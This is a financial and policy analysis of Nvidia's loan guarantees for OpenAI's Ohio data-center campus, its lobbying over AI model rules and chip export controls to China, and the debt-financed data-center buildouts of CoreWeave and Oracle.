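The opening clauses of the model contract that Nvidia attached to its July report record that the landlord would sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during one trading day in July on reports that it might guarantee $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). By August 14 the reported figure was under $120 billion, and the companies settled on $105 billion three days later.

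### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia would probably owe SB Energy's lenders nothing if OpenAI failed tomorrow, because each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on that part of the campus begins. The campus has nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028. The $105 billion ceiling applies only once all nine are running, and the amount for each phase shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the support also depends on progress with financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

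Suppose OpenAI misses its rent or becomes insolvent in the third year of a lease. Under the model contract, the landlord can call on Nvidia only if it has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. It must spend the tenant's security deposit and any debt reserve on overdue costs before asking Nvidia to cover them, and it must also pursue the tenant's parent company and insurers. Nvidia can then take over the lease or nominate another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant, have the landlord sell the property, let the lease end, or postpone the decision for up to a year while covering certain payments.

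If nobody takes over the lease, Nvidia may owe a lump sum. The company has redacted the formula, but the contract is called a residual value guaranty and sets a "guaranteed minimum value" for each phase, which suggests that Nvidia would pay the difference if the property sold for less. If the guaranteed value had fallen to $10 billion by the third year and the property sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would pay about $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it might not be able to if it were bankrupt.

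Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, read the guarantee as supporting the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. Nine days later, Nvidia's quarterly report described it as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments". The model contract partly fits both descriptions, since a missed payment can trigger the guarantee and the value of the property seems to determine most of what Nvidia would owe. The distinction matters less than it seems to, because Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has failed to.

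Two redactions in the contract leave Nvidia's possible liability unclear. The contract defines a termination payment for the period before a building is ready, but does not disclose its size or who would owe it. Another clause lets an undisclosed item raise Nvidia's liability under an individual guarantee above that guarantee's limit, although the contract caps all the Ohio guarantees together at $105 billion.

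Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating or replaces the obligation with a bank guarantee. Otherwise it lasts for the full twenty-year lease, which spans several generations of chips and runs far beyond forecasts of OpenAI's finances.

### Guarantees, orders and shares

By late October 2026, the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Ohio accounts for up to $105 billion of that. The rest had grown from $3.5 billion in the summer to about $13 billion. Nvidia had not paid anything under the guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

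Press reports often add the guarantees to very different commitments. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reached a total of $581 billion in August by adding together supply orders, guarantees, leases and $101 billion of shares. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion in its headline and, in its summary, at $540 billion for suppliers and customers together. Nvidia's August figures show why such totals are hard to interpret.

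| Item | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for memory, manufacturing and other supplies | $279 billion | Mostly by January 2029 |
| Guarantees of partners' leases | $108.5 billion | Only if a partner defaults |
| Agreements to rent AI clouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion | If the clouds find no other customers |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion | Over about 15 years, if nobody takes them over |
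| Shares already bought | $99 billion | Already paid |
| Promised purchases of shares | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027 |

The supply orders are the largest item and the hardest to get out of. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly because Nvidia was securing memory chips. Some agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order, but changes can cost money. If demand holds up, Nvidia will sell the resulting chips for about four times what they cost to make.

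The $99 billion of shares, by contrast, can lose value but can't oblige Nvidia to pay more money. Nvidia held about $40 billion of shares in January 2026 and spent another $42 billion on them in the next six months, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Its gains on shares in the 2026 period were $23.7 billion, a sixth of its pre-tax profit. The holdings include stakes in AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, cloud companies, listed firms and funds that finance data centers.

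Nvidia also gives customers credit that these figures leave out, by allowing some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year to pay. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* put the average wait for payment at 60 days, up from 45 a quarter earlier. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with large financial firms, aimed at raising more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may promise to support the value of part of some projects, so its guarantees could keep growing.

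Three direct customers accounted for 44 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for others, so the figure doesn't show who ends up with the chips. Nvidia discloses that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia owns part of OpenAI and will guarantee its rent, and if OpenAI is the unnamed company, Nvidia also depends on it for sales.

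### What the guarantee buys

Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the Ohio campus to bring in $150-200 billion of revenue. That estimate appears to refer to the first 4.25 gigawatts, because it would then come to $35-47 billion per gigawatt, below the $50-60 billion that Nvidia has given as the whole cost of a gigawatt. At Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75 percent, its gross profit on the first generation would be $112-150 billion, enough to cover the full $105 billion ceiling.

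The phases limit the risk further. If the nine phases were equal, each would add about $11.7 billion to Nvidia's exposure and bring in $12.5-16.7 billion of gross profit from its first set of chips. A default after three phases would leave Nvidia liable for only those three, and Nvidia would already have earned the profit on them, provided that OpenAI had paid for its chips.

But this comparison assumes that the guarantee caused every chip sale in Ohio. Nvidia has more demand than it can supply, and without the campus OpenAI would probably have put many of the same chips somewhere else. If the guarantee caused only a fifth of the sales, the extra gross profit would be $22-30 billion. The guarantee would then pay for itself only if the chance of losing the full $105 billion were below roughly 21-29 percent. If Nvidia could recover half of the value by finding a new tenant, it could tolerate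 twice that chance.

Exclusivity may be worth more to Nvidia than the extra sales. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and to develop its own with Broadcom, and the guarantee largely keeps those chips out of one of the biggest sites in the country. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said when announcing the deal that OpenAI could upgrade the site with each new generation of chips, so one guarantee could help Nvidia sell chips three or four times. The later sales would depend on OpenAI surviving and on new chips improving enough to be worth buying.

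### Lucent, Cisco and the telecom crash

Equipment makers last financed their customers on this scale in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. By 2000 Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone network equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a start-up that offered wireless internet connections to offices. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more and Winstar went bankrupt. Many other new carriers failed around the same time, so Lucent lost both its loans and the buyers of its equipment.

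Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to its business as Lucent's were. They total $118 billion, a quarter of the roughly $463 billion Nvidia would sell in a year at the pace of the quarter that ended in October 2026. The clearest difference is in profits. Lucent earned little more than $1 billion in 2000, so its promises equaled several years of profit. In November Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for a single quarter, so less than two quarters' profit would cover every guarantee in full.

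Today's arrangement seems sounder for other reasons too. Lucent lent its customers money to buy equipment that was worth little once they failed, while Nvidia is backing buildings with power connections that another tenant could use. Hyperscalers, which can still fund much of their spending from their own cash, supplied 55 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter. In August, Kress argued that Nvidia's risk was limited because AI developers would account for only about a quarter of its business in the following year and it could redirect equipment to other customers (Fortune, 2026). Customers are also using AI chips heavily, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the 1990s sat unused for years.

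Cisco's experience is a better guide to what could go wrong. Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, was highly profitable and had promised its customers around $2.4 billion in financing, much less than Lucent had. Its sales still fell 30 percent in one quarter in early 2001, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, largely parts it had ordered for sales that never came. Cisco survived, but its share price did not regain its 2000 peak until December 2025.

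By this comparison, Nvidia's supply orders are a bigger worry than its guarantees. The orders due in its fiscal year 2028 total $87 billion, about three-quarters of its current annual spending on making its products. They would exceed its needs only if sales fell by more than a quarter from their current level, a large fall but smaller than the one Cisco suffered.

Kress's argument is weaker if OpenAI fails because customers are paying less for AI generally. Nvidia can redirect chips when one customer fails for its own reasons, such as bad management or a lost lawsuit, but it would struggle to do so in a wider downturn, when empty data centers would be hard to fill. Nvidia would also have to pay out on the guarantees when it could least afford to, because its stakes in AI companies would have lost value and the profits that now make the guarantees look small would have shrunk.

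### What a limit on training would cost

If a law restricted the training of new frontier models for two years, and AI developers cut their purchases of Nvidia chips by 40 percent as a result, Nvidia would lose about 10 percent of its revenue. This assumes, as Kress estimates, that these developers account for a quarter of its business. At Nvidia's current pace, the lost revenue would be about $46 billion a year, and the lost gross profit around $35 billion a year, or $69 billion over the two years. The losses could be larger, because hyperscalers also train frontier models, or smaller, if developers bought more chips to run existing models.

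Nvidia's shares in other companies would probably lose value too. A 30 percent fall would reduce its $99 billion of holdings by about $30 billion. Nvidia would lose no cash unless it sold, but the loss would reduce its reported profit, just as the gains have increased it.

The guarantee gives Nvidia a different interest. Before 2028, a limit on training would probably cost it nothing as a guarantor, since no phase will have begun. After that, a limit could make a default by OpenAI either less or more likely. OpenAI spends heavily on training, so a limit that also bound its competitors might let it save money and pay its rent more reliably from sales of existing models. But if investors have been funding OpenAI in the hope of much better models, a limit could lead them to withdraw.

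As a guarantor, Nvidia is in much the same position as a lender, with more to lose from an accident than to gain from brilliant models. The Ohio guarantee alone would give Nvidia some reason to favor rules that made disasters less likely, even if they slowed growth. But Nvidia's interest as a seller is so large that this effect is hard to detect. Nvidia would have to expect a very large reduction in the chance of default before it accepted a loss of $35 billion a year to protect a guarantee capped at $105 billion.

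Existing laws are far less strict than this example. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't limit training, so if Nvidia strongly opposes such laws, the most likely financial reason is that it expects stricter ones to follow.

Nvidia's warnings to shareholders suggest a further motive. In its July report, the company says that restrictions on frontier models could raise costs, delay new systems and reduce the number of "new entrants and customers". It warns separately that rules limiting its support for open models, which anyone can download and run, could hurt its business. Open models let thousands of companies run AI on their own chips. If a few large developers dominated the market, they could bargain harder over prices or design their own chips. Nvidia therefore has reason to dislike rules that favor established developers, even when they leave the total amount of training unchanged.

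The same report has one main paragraph on model rules and several pages on export controls. When Nvidia lists what could go wrong with its guarantees, it mentions government obstacles to building or operating data centers, such as permitting delays, but not rules on models. This fits the structure of the Ohio deal, in which a construction delay postpones both the guarantee and the chip sales, but risk factors are legal boilerplate and deserve only modest weight.

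### What Nvidia has asked for

Nvidia took a public position on model rules before it began guaranteeing its customers' debts. In September 2023 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, told a US Senate subcommittee that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction, but he accepted that high-risk uses of AI might need licenses. That month Nvidia also joined other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their models for security risks before release. Neither voluntary testing nor licenses for particular uses would limit how much computing power developers could buy.

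Huang was blunter in June 2025, when he said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything said by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had warned of severe dangers from AI. Huang argued that developers should do safety work in the open. That December he told reporters in Washington that separate rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt, and called for a single federal standard. In January 2026 he said that AI companies asking governments for more regulation had a conflict of interest. Nvidia, which by then had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, also had a conflict of interest.

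Nvidia's exposure grew over this period while its message stayed much the same. Its holdings of shares in private companies rose from about $3.4 billion in January 2025 to $47.9 billion in July 2026, even after it moved some holdings to another category when the companies went public. Its lease guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in January 2026 to $118 billion by October. Dally's testimony came years before the Ohio deal, so the guarantees can't have caused the position he set out, though they may have made it harder to abandon.

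The chip business could still explain Nvidia's stance. The company already depended on data center sales in 2023, and a chip seller has the same reason to resist limits on computing whether or not it guarantees its customers' rent. The guarantees came too late to be the original motive, but money could still have been a motive. A simpler possibility is that Dally and Huang meant what they said. Many researchers with no shares in Nvidia also doubted that AI was about to escape human control.

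Companies don't have to report how much they spend lobbying on each subject, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell how much it spent on rules for AI models. Nvidia disclosed $640,000 of federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025. In 2025 the US government also began to require a license for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which led to a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia's campaign in Washington was mainly about export limits, a separate dispute in which some of its own customers took the other side.

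The totals are also tiny relative to Nvidia's profit. At $65.3 billion a quarter, the company earns about $30 million an hour, so even $10 million of lobbying a year would equal about twenty minutes of profit. Nvidia could have spent far more if it had thought model rules were an urgent threat. Perhaps it didn't think so, or perhaps its chief executive, who could speak directly to the president, had little need of lobbyists.

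Huang's departure may eventually help to show how much of Nvidia's stance came from his convictions and how much from the company's interests. Nvidia announced on November 12, 2026, that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) linked the resignation to reports about his personal conduct and a board inquiry, not to any dispute over AI policy. Nvidia's orders, shares and guarantees were the same the next day. If the company's stance on model rules softens under a new leader while its finances stay similar, Huang's own views probably mattered a good deal.

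Kress, who became interim chief executive, had defended the investments and guarantees as finance chief. In her statement with the November results, she praised the launch of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and said the company's plans were on track, but she did not mention regulation. Three weeks is too short to detect a change in policy, and the first lobbying reports covering any of her time in charge are not due until January 2027.

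## Chip export bills that divided Nvidia from its customers

Nvidia has campaigned in Washington mainly against limits on its sales to China. Bills to tighten those limits have set it against some of its biggest customers, because cloud companies waiting for chips would rather not compete with Chinese buyers for them.

### How the limits work

The US Commerce Department decides which chips need an export license mostly by a score called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it calculates with. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have needed a license for export to China. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It scores just under 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs trained models better than one would expect from its score.

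The export rules apply to chip shipments. A Chinese company that rents H100s in a Malaysian data center imports nothing, and the data center's operator usually needs no further license. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were seeking more of these rentals because they feared Washington would soon block the practice, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

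In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control this wider trade with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or "diffusion rule". The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, about 120, each faced a default cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though approved companies could ship more. The rule also limited exports of the most advanced closed models for the first time.

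Nvidia and Oracle immediately attacked the rule. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to lift the caps on friendly countries such as India and Switzerland, where Microsoft was building data centers. Anthropic asked officials to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule.

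| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a license for the H20 |
| May 2025 | The administration abandons the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | Trump confirms that Nvidia will pay the government 15 percent of certain revenue from China |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of its defense bill, and Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to China |
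| February 2026 | Commerce grants the first small H200 licenses |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers add the AI Overwatch Act to the next defense bill |
| December 2026 | The last senator whose approval was needed backs adding three chip bills to that defense bill |

In 2025 lawyers questioned the 15 percent payment because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200 terms avoid this problem by taxing the chips as imports. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. According to Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended in April 2026, they are subject to a 25 percent US import tariff before they leave for China.

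### Safety, security or trade

People who defend chip limits as a safety measure argue that chips are much easier to withhold than software or ideas. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is the most practical input to AI for governments to control, because it is physical, measurable and made by very few companies. If fewer developers can train frontier models, governments also have fewer developers to supervise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that controls could give democracies a lead over China, and that they could use part of this lead to make AI safer.

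That last step is the weakest, because the export rules don't require American companies to use a lead for caution, and they could instead use it to go faster. A chip barred from China may also be used to train a model in the United States, leaving the world's total computing power unchanged. In that case, limiting Chinese purchases would slow capability growth in China and might speed it up in the United States.

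Most of the senators behind the 2026 bills speak about national security. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records how they opened the hearing on December 3. The chairman, the Republican Tim Scott, described a race to control machine intelligence that the United States had to win. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to restrain AI development, but she treated keeping chips from the Chinese military as a cause people could support whatever their views on regulating AI.

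Critics also doubt that the limits hold China back for long. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in August 2025 that the restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China", according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. If he is right, the United States is slowly losing its best means of influencing Chinese developers. The opposing view is that Chinese chipmakers would have expanded anyway, because Beijing has wanted independence from American chips for years.

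### A place in the queue

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act) had a more commercial design than earlier limits. Under the text that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, brought forward in 2025, a company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to China or another restricted country would have had to certify that American buyers had the right of first refusal. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that the export would not create one, and that foreign buyers would not get better prices or terms than Americans.

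The backlog condition matters most to a buyer. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips. American companies would buy all of them at $30,000 each, and Chinese companies would buy 20 at $33,000 each. If Nvidia may sell to anyone, the Americans must offer $33,000 per chip to get all 100, and Nvidia collects an extra $300,000. A right of first refusal wouldn't help them much, because it only lets them match the Chinese offer. Under the backlog condition, Nvidia can't sell to the Chinese companies while American orders are waiting, so the price can stay at $30,000. In practice, Nvidia sets prices and decides whose order ships first, so American buyers would probably have benefited more through faster delivery than through lower prices.

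In October 2025, the Senate passed its version of the annual defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The House version did not, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the act. Nvidia said the act was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and said it never deprived American customers to serve others. The White House also urged lawmakers to leave the act out. On December 3, 2025, Huang met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). He told reporters that day that the act would do more damage than the diffusion rule. The final defense bill omitted it.

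The rules for the H200 kept part of the idea. In January 2026 Commerce made exporters certify that American buyers had enough supply and that making chips for China would not take factory capacity from them. It also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Officials can loosen these conditions without Congress, so they are much less valuable to a buyer than a statute would have been.

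Banks then became the Senate champion of the AI Overwatch Act, which began in the House. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version that leaders have agreed to add to the new defense bill. It would forbid sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. American buyers would no longer need priority access to Blackwells, because Chinese buyers could not purchase them.

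### Did Microsoft and Amazon turn on Nvidia?

The Wall Street Journal first reported that Microsoft had openly supported the GAIN AI Act and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate aides they supported it too, according to unnamed people. Anthropic also supported the bill, while Google and Meta had not taken a position. Headlines in November 2025, including one in The American Bazaar, described both Amazon and Microsoft as supporting tighter limits on chip exports to China, without distinguishing Microsoft's public support from Amazon's private support.

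The evidence that Microsoft supported the bill is good, but the evidence for Amazon rests on unnamed sources. Lobbying disclosures don't show which side a company took. Neither company seems to have campaigned for the bill nearly as hard as Nvidia fought it.

A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's support than it first appears. In the autumn of 2025, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft's biggest constraint was power and that it might have chips in storage it couldn't plug in. A company in that position gains little from getting chips sooner. Microsoft could have gained more from an exemption in a later draft of the bill, which would have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to their own data centers in many foreign countries without a separate license for each shipment. Concern about its overseas data centers had also led Microsoft to object to the diffusion rule.

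Microsoft opposed one export rule and supported another within a year, and both positions suited a cloud company that wants to expand abroad. Oracle's objection to the diffusion rule also fits its business, since it rents out computing in Malaysia to customers that include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Meta does not fit this explanation well. It was one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips and rented little computing to others, so it should have welcomed priority over Chinese buyers, yet it stayed out of the dispute. Perhaps it already had all the chips it could install, or did not want to offend a supplier that decides who gets the next generation first. Google's silence is easier to understand because it designs its own AI chips, and Amazon's preference for private conversations could also reflect how much it still buys from Nvidia.

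### What Nvidia has at stake in China

China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. That was about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue.

Export rules can cut off revenue quickly, as they did with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the license requirement stopped shipments. It then took a $4.5 billion charge, about one-fourth of its net income for the quarter, for H20s it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. It had designed the chip for China, so it could not simply send the stock to customers elsewhere. By November 2025 the company had earned only about $50 million from H20s under licenses, according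 to Game Industry Library (2025). A 15 percent payment on that sum would be $7.5 million.

H200 sales to China had brought in no revenue by the end of April 2026. Nvidia said then that it did not know whether China would let the chips in, and Faisal reports that the company has since stopped selling them there. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips, so Nvidia would have lost some of this revenue even without any US rule. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter also assumes no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

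Nvidia was therefore lobbying mainly for sales it might make later. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year. At a 75 percent gross margin, those sales would yield $37.5 billion in gross profit, or $25 billion if Nvidia had to absorb a 25 percent tariff on the full price. That is somewhat less than the $35 billion or so a year that a strict limit on training frontier models might cost Nvidia, but the China sales are a much more immediate possibility.

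Even $25 billion overstates what a ban costs Nvidia while chips are scarce, because it can sell American companies the chips it can't sell Chinese ones. China is worth more to Nvidia as insurance against a fall in American demand. Nvidia's supply commitments had grown to $390 billion by October, so it would badly want other customers if that happened. American buyers have the opposite interest, because they could demand lower prices in a slump if Nvidia had nowhere else to sell.

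Nvidia also has reason to worry about Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Most AI developers use Nvidia's software tools, which makes switching to other chips expensive. If Chinese developers had to learn Huawei's tools, Huawei might later win customers in other countries. Huang has often made this argument, presenting it as a concern for American leadership. The argument may be right, but it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

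### Chips that report where they are

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 after reports of large-scale smuggling. His bill would have required companies to equip controlled chips with a way to check their location before exporting them, and to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere else. The version now headed for the defense bill would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal.

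A trusted server can locate a chip without a satellite receiver. The server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs an answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least 25 milliseconds. A reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometers away.

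The method can't identify who is using the chip. A server in Singapore would get the same quick answer from a chip rented by a local bank as from one rented by a Chinese AI developer. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce act against rentals like the Chinese developer's. Tracking is still useful against smuggling, and Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his answer to Scott: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

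Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking at first. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, argued that hidden controls in chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained such controls, so the company had commercial as well as engineering reasons to object. But in November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

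Location tracking is better for a chip seller than the alternatives, because officials who can't tell which chips in Malaysia stay there may stop sales to Malaysia altogether. Honest cloud companies would lose little by reporting where their chips are. Tracking would probably hurt intermediaries that resell chips illegally and, once Congress also restricts remote access, data centers in Southeast Asia with Chinese tenants.

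### The lobbyists and the scandal

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two chipmakers were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. AMD had its own reason to object, since in 2025 it expected a charge of up to $800 million on chips it had designed for China. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight Banks's GAIN AI Act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

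Banks's figure is hard to check because lobbying forms don't break spending down by bill. He may have attributed most of Nvidia's 2025 lobbying budget to this bill.

Nvidia's tone changed between September and December, following a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia's finances don't explain the change, because China was a tiny part of its sales throughout. Beijing has denied that Alice Huang is a spy. Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that he had resigned over the scandal but was chief executive again by the end of November, after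 Trump vouched for him.

The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, would press US allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The bill might even help Nvidia, because Huawei depends on Chinese factories that use such machines.

### Convictions and Chinese competitors

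Banks and Warren agree on little else, and neither sells chips, so their shared support for the bills suggests that fear of the Chinese military would have produced tighter limits without Microsoft's help. The companies' lobbying may have mattered more in blocking limits, when Nvidia and the White House kept the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defense bill.

Commercial rivalry with Chinese companies is another possible motive, and it is hard to separate from patriotism. Microsoft and Amazon compete abroad with the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, which need advanced chips to offer similar services. American AI developers compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. These American companies can sincerely believe that China should not have the best chips and also expect to earn more if it doesn't.

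Anthropic's conduct makes it easier to distinguish belief from financial interest than most companies' conduct does. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest in the company, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling H200s to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also trains its models on Google and Amazon chips, so angering Nvidia was less risky for it than for other developers. But in September 2025 it had also stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No law required it to do so, and the customers could turn to its competitors.

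## CoreWeave, Oracle and Meta: data centers built on borrowed money

Nvidia lost almost all of its Chinese sales but remained highly profitable. A company that has borrowed to build data centers would find such a loss harder to absorb, because it owes its lenders fixed payments on fixed dates. CoreWeave, Oracle and Meta have all used other people's money to build, but their contracts differ in who bears the loss if the buildings or chips lose value.

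Suppose a site costs $100 and its owner borrows $80 of that. If the site's value falls by 10 percent, to $90, the owner still owes $80, so its stake halves from $20 to $10. A 10 percent rise would increase the stake by half. Debt also makes delays expensive. A company that owes $10 billion at 9 percent interest pays $900 million a year, so opening six months late costs it $450 million in interest before it collects any rent.

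### CoreWeave borrows against chips and contracts

CoreWeave buys many of its Nvidia chips with delayed-draw term loans, in which a lender commits a sum and the borrower draws it in stages as the equipment arrives. The borrower is usually a subsidiary that holds the chips and the customer contracts. Customers' payments go toward the loan first, and the parent company can spend what remains. In May 2024 the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan of this kind.

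These loans have since reached a wider group of lenders. In 2025 CoreWeave borrowed at 4 to 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark US overnight interest rate. Early in 2026 it arranged an $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating. A $3.1 billion loan followed in May. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes it as the first of its type that banks sold publicly and investors could trade. A loan like this can be safer than CoreWeave itself if a customer as financially strong as Microsoft has signed the rental contract.

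CoreWeave also sells bonds with no collateral behind them, including $2.75 billion of notes sold in April 2026 that pay 9.75 percent and fall due in 2031, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40 percent in October amid fears of an AI bubble, as trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) reported. In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields.

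Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that CoreWeave expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next contract-backed loan, about half what its junk bonds (those rated below investment grade) now yield. That implies a junk bond yield of roughly 14 to 15 percent. At 14.5 percent, $100 of face value in the April notes would sell for about $85.

CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Its interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, up from $310 million a year earlier. Its operating income of $207 million covered about a quarter of the bill, and it reported a net loss of $709 million. It filled the gap with new money, including $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, and a $2.6 billion loan. It also expected customers to pay about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

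The case for lending to CoreWeave rests on its contracts. At the end of September, customers had committed to $132.5 billion of future revenue, up from $104 billion in June and nearly three times CoreWeave's debt. But CoreWeave must spend heavily before it can collect that revenue. For 2026, it planned $37-39 billion of capital spending and expected revenue of $13.0-13.3 billion.

CoreWeave's leases will probably outlast its customers' contracts. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists $38.5 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025, mostly for data centers, with terms of five to seventeen years. Another site, not included in that total, will add $13.5-14.4 billion in rent over sixteen years. CoreWeave assumes its chips will last six years. If customers don't renew, it could owe a decade of rent on a data center whose equipment is obsolete.

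If chips or data centers lose value, CoreWeave's shareholders bear the first loss and its unsecured bondholders come next. Lenders with customer contracts and chips as collateral are better protected, and Nvidia has also promised to rent some of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. A recent $2.6 billion loan gives lenders less protection because it is designed to finance shorter customer contracts, whereas the contracts behind earlier loans of this type lasted until the debt was due.

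### Oracle borrows on its own name

Oracle sells its own bonds and uses the money to fill data centers for a few very large tenants. Its bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including a software business that still brings in $4.9 billion a quarter from support contracts alone, enough to pay the interest more than three times over.

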